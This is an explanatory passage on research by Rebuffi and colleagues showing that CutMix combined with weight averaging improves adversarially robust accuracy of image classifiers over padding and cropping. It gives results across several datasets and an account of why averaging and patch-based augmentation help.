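Without weight averaging, simple cropping added more than 11 points, so the earlier failures were only failures to improve on cropping with further augmentation. CutMix without averaging did no better than cropping, as Rice and colleagues found for other methods. With averaging, CutMix gained about 5 points and beat cropping by 3.

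CutMix also outperformed padding and cropping on other networks and datasets, by varying amounts. All the networks below used weight averaging and were attacked with the same budget.

| Dataset and network | Padding and cropping | CutMix |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 52.3% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 57.2% | 60.1% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 28.8% | 30.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, WRN-28-10 | 21.8% | 23.8% |
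| SVHN, WRN-28-10 | 56.8% | 57.3% |

The 60.1% was a record at the time for CIFAR-10 without extra pictures. The gain on SVHN was small, probably because its photographs often show several digits, so a pasted patch can add a digit that conflicts with the label. Clean accuracy usually rose too, but for ResNet-18 it fell from 83.1% to 80.6%, perhaps because a small network can't easily learn from mixed and attacked pictures at once.

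### Why weight averaging mattered

Averaging the weights works somewhat like averaging the outputs of several networks. The two give nearly the same result if the network's output changes almost linearly with its weights over the range being averaged. Combining networks helps most when they are equally good but make different mistakes.

With CutMix, a single training run can produce versions of a network that are about equally robust but make different errors. Rebuffi and colleagues saved one network at three points late in training, and its robust accuracy was 53.2%, 53.1% and 52.9%. On the 10,000 test pictures, each version made an average of 888 errors that neither of the others made. With padding and cropping alone, robust overfitting sets in after the learning rate drops, so later versions are less robust and make the average worse.

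The best length of the average fits this explanation. For padding and cropping, robust accuracy peaked at $\tau = 0.9925$, which covers roughly the last 130 steps, and longer averages did worse. For CutMix, robust accuracy kept rising up to $\tau = 0.999$, the highest value tested. Voting between separately trained networks gave similar evidence, with two CutMix networks together reaching 56.4%, almost 4 points more than one alone.

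Reducing robust overfitting is not enough, though. MixUp also prevented it, but gained only 0.9 points over padding and cropping when both used averaging. MixUp worked best when the blended picture stayed close to one of the originals. Cutout and CutMix worked best with large patches, about 20 pixels wide on a 32-pixel picture, or 39% of its area. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that blending destroys fine detail everywhere, while a patch leaves the detail intact on either side of its edge. In support, they found that inverting the colours or reducing the number of brightness levels also harmed robustness.

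CutMix made ordinary networks easier to attack but gave the best results in adversarial training. This is possibly because an ordinary network can use any predictive pattern in the mixed pictures, even a fragile one. Adversarial training already penalises fragile patterns, so CutMix may help there mainly by reducing overfitting.
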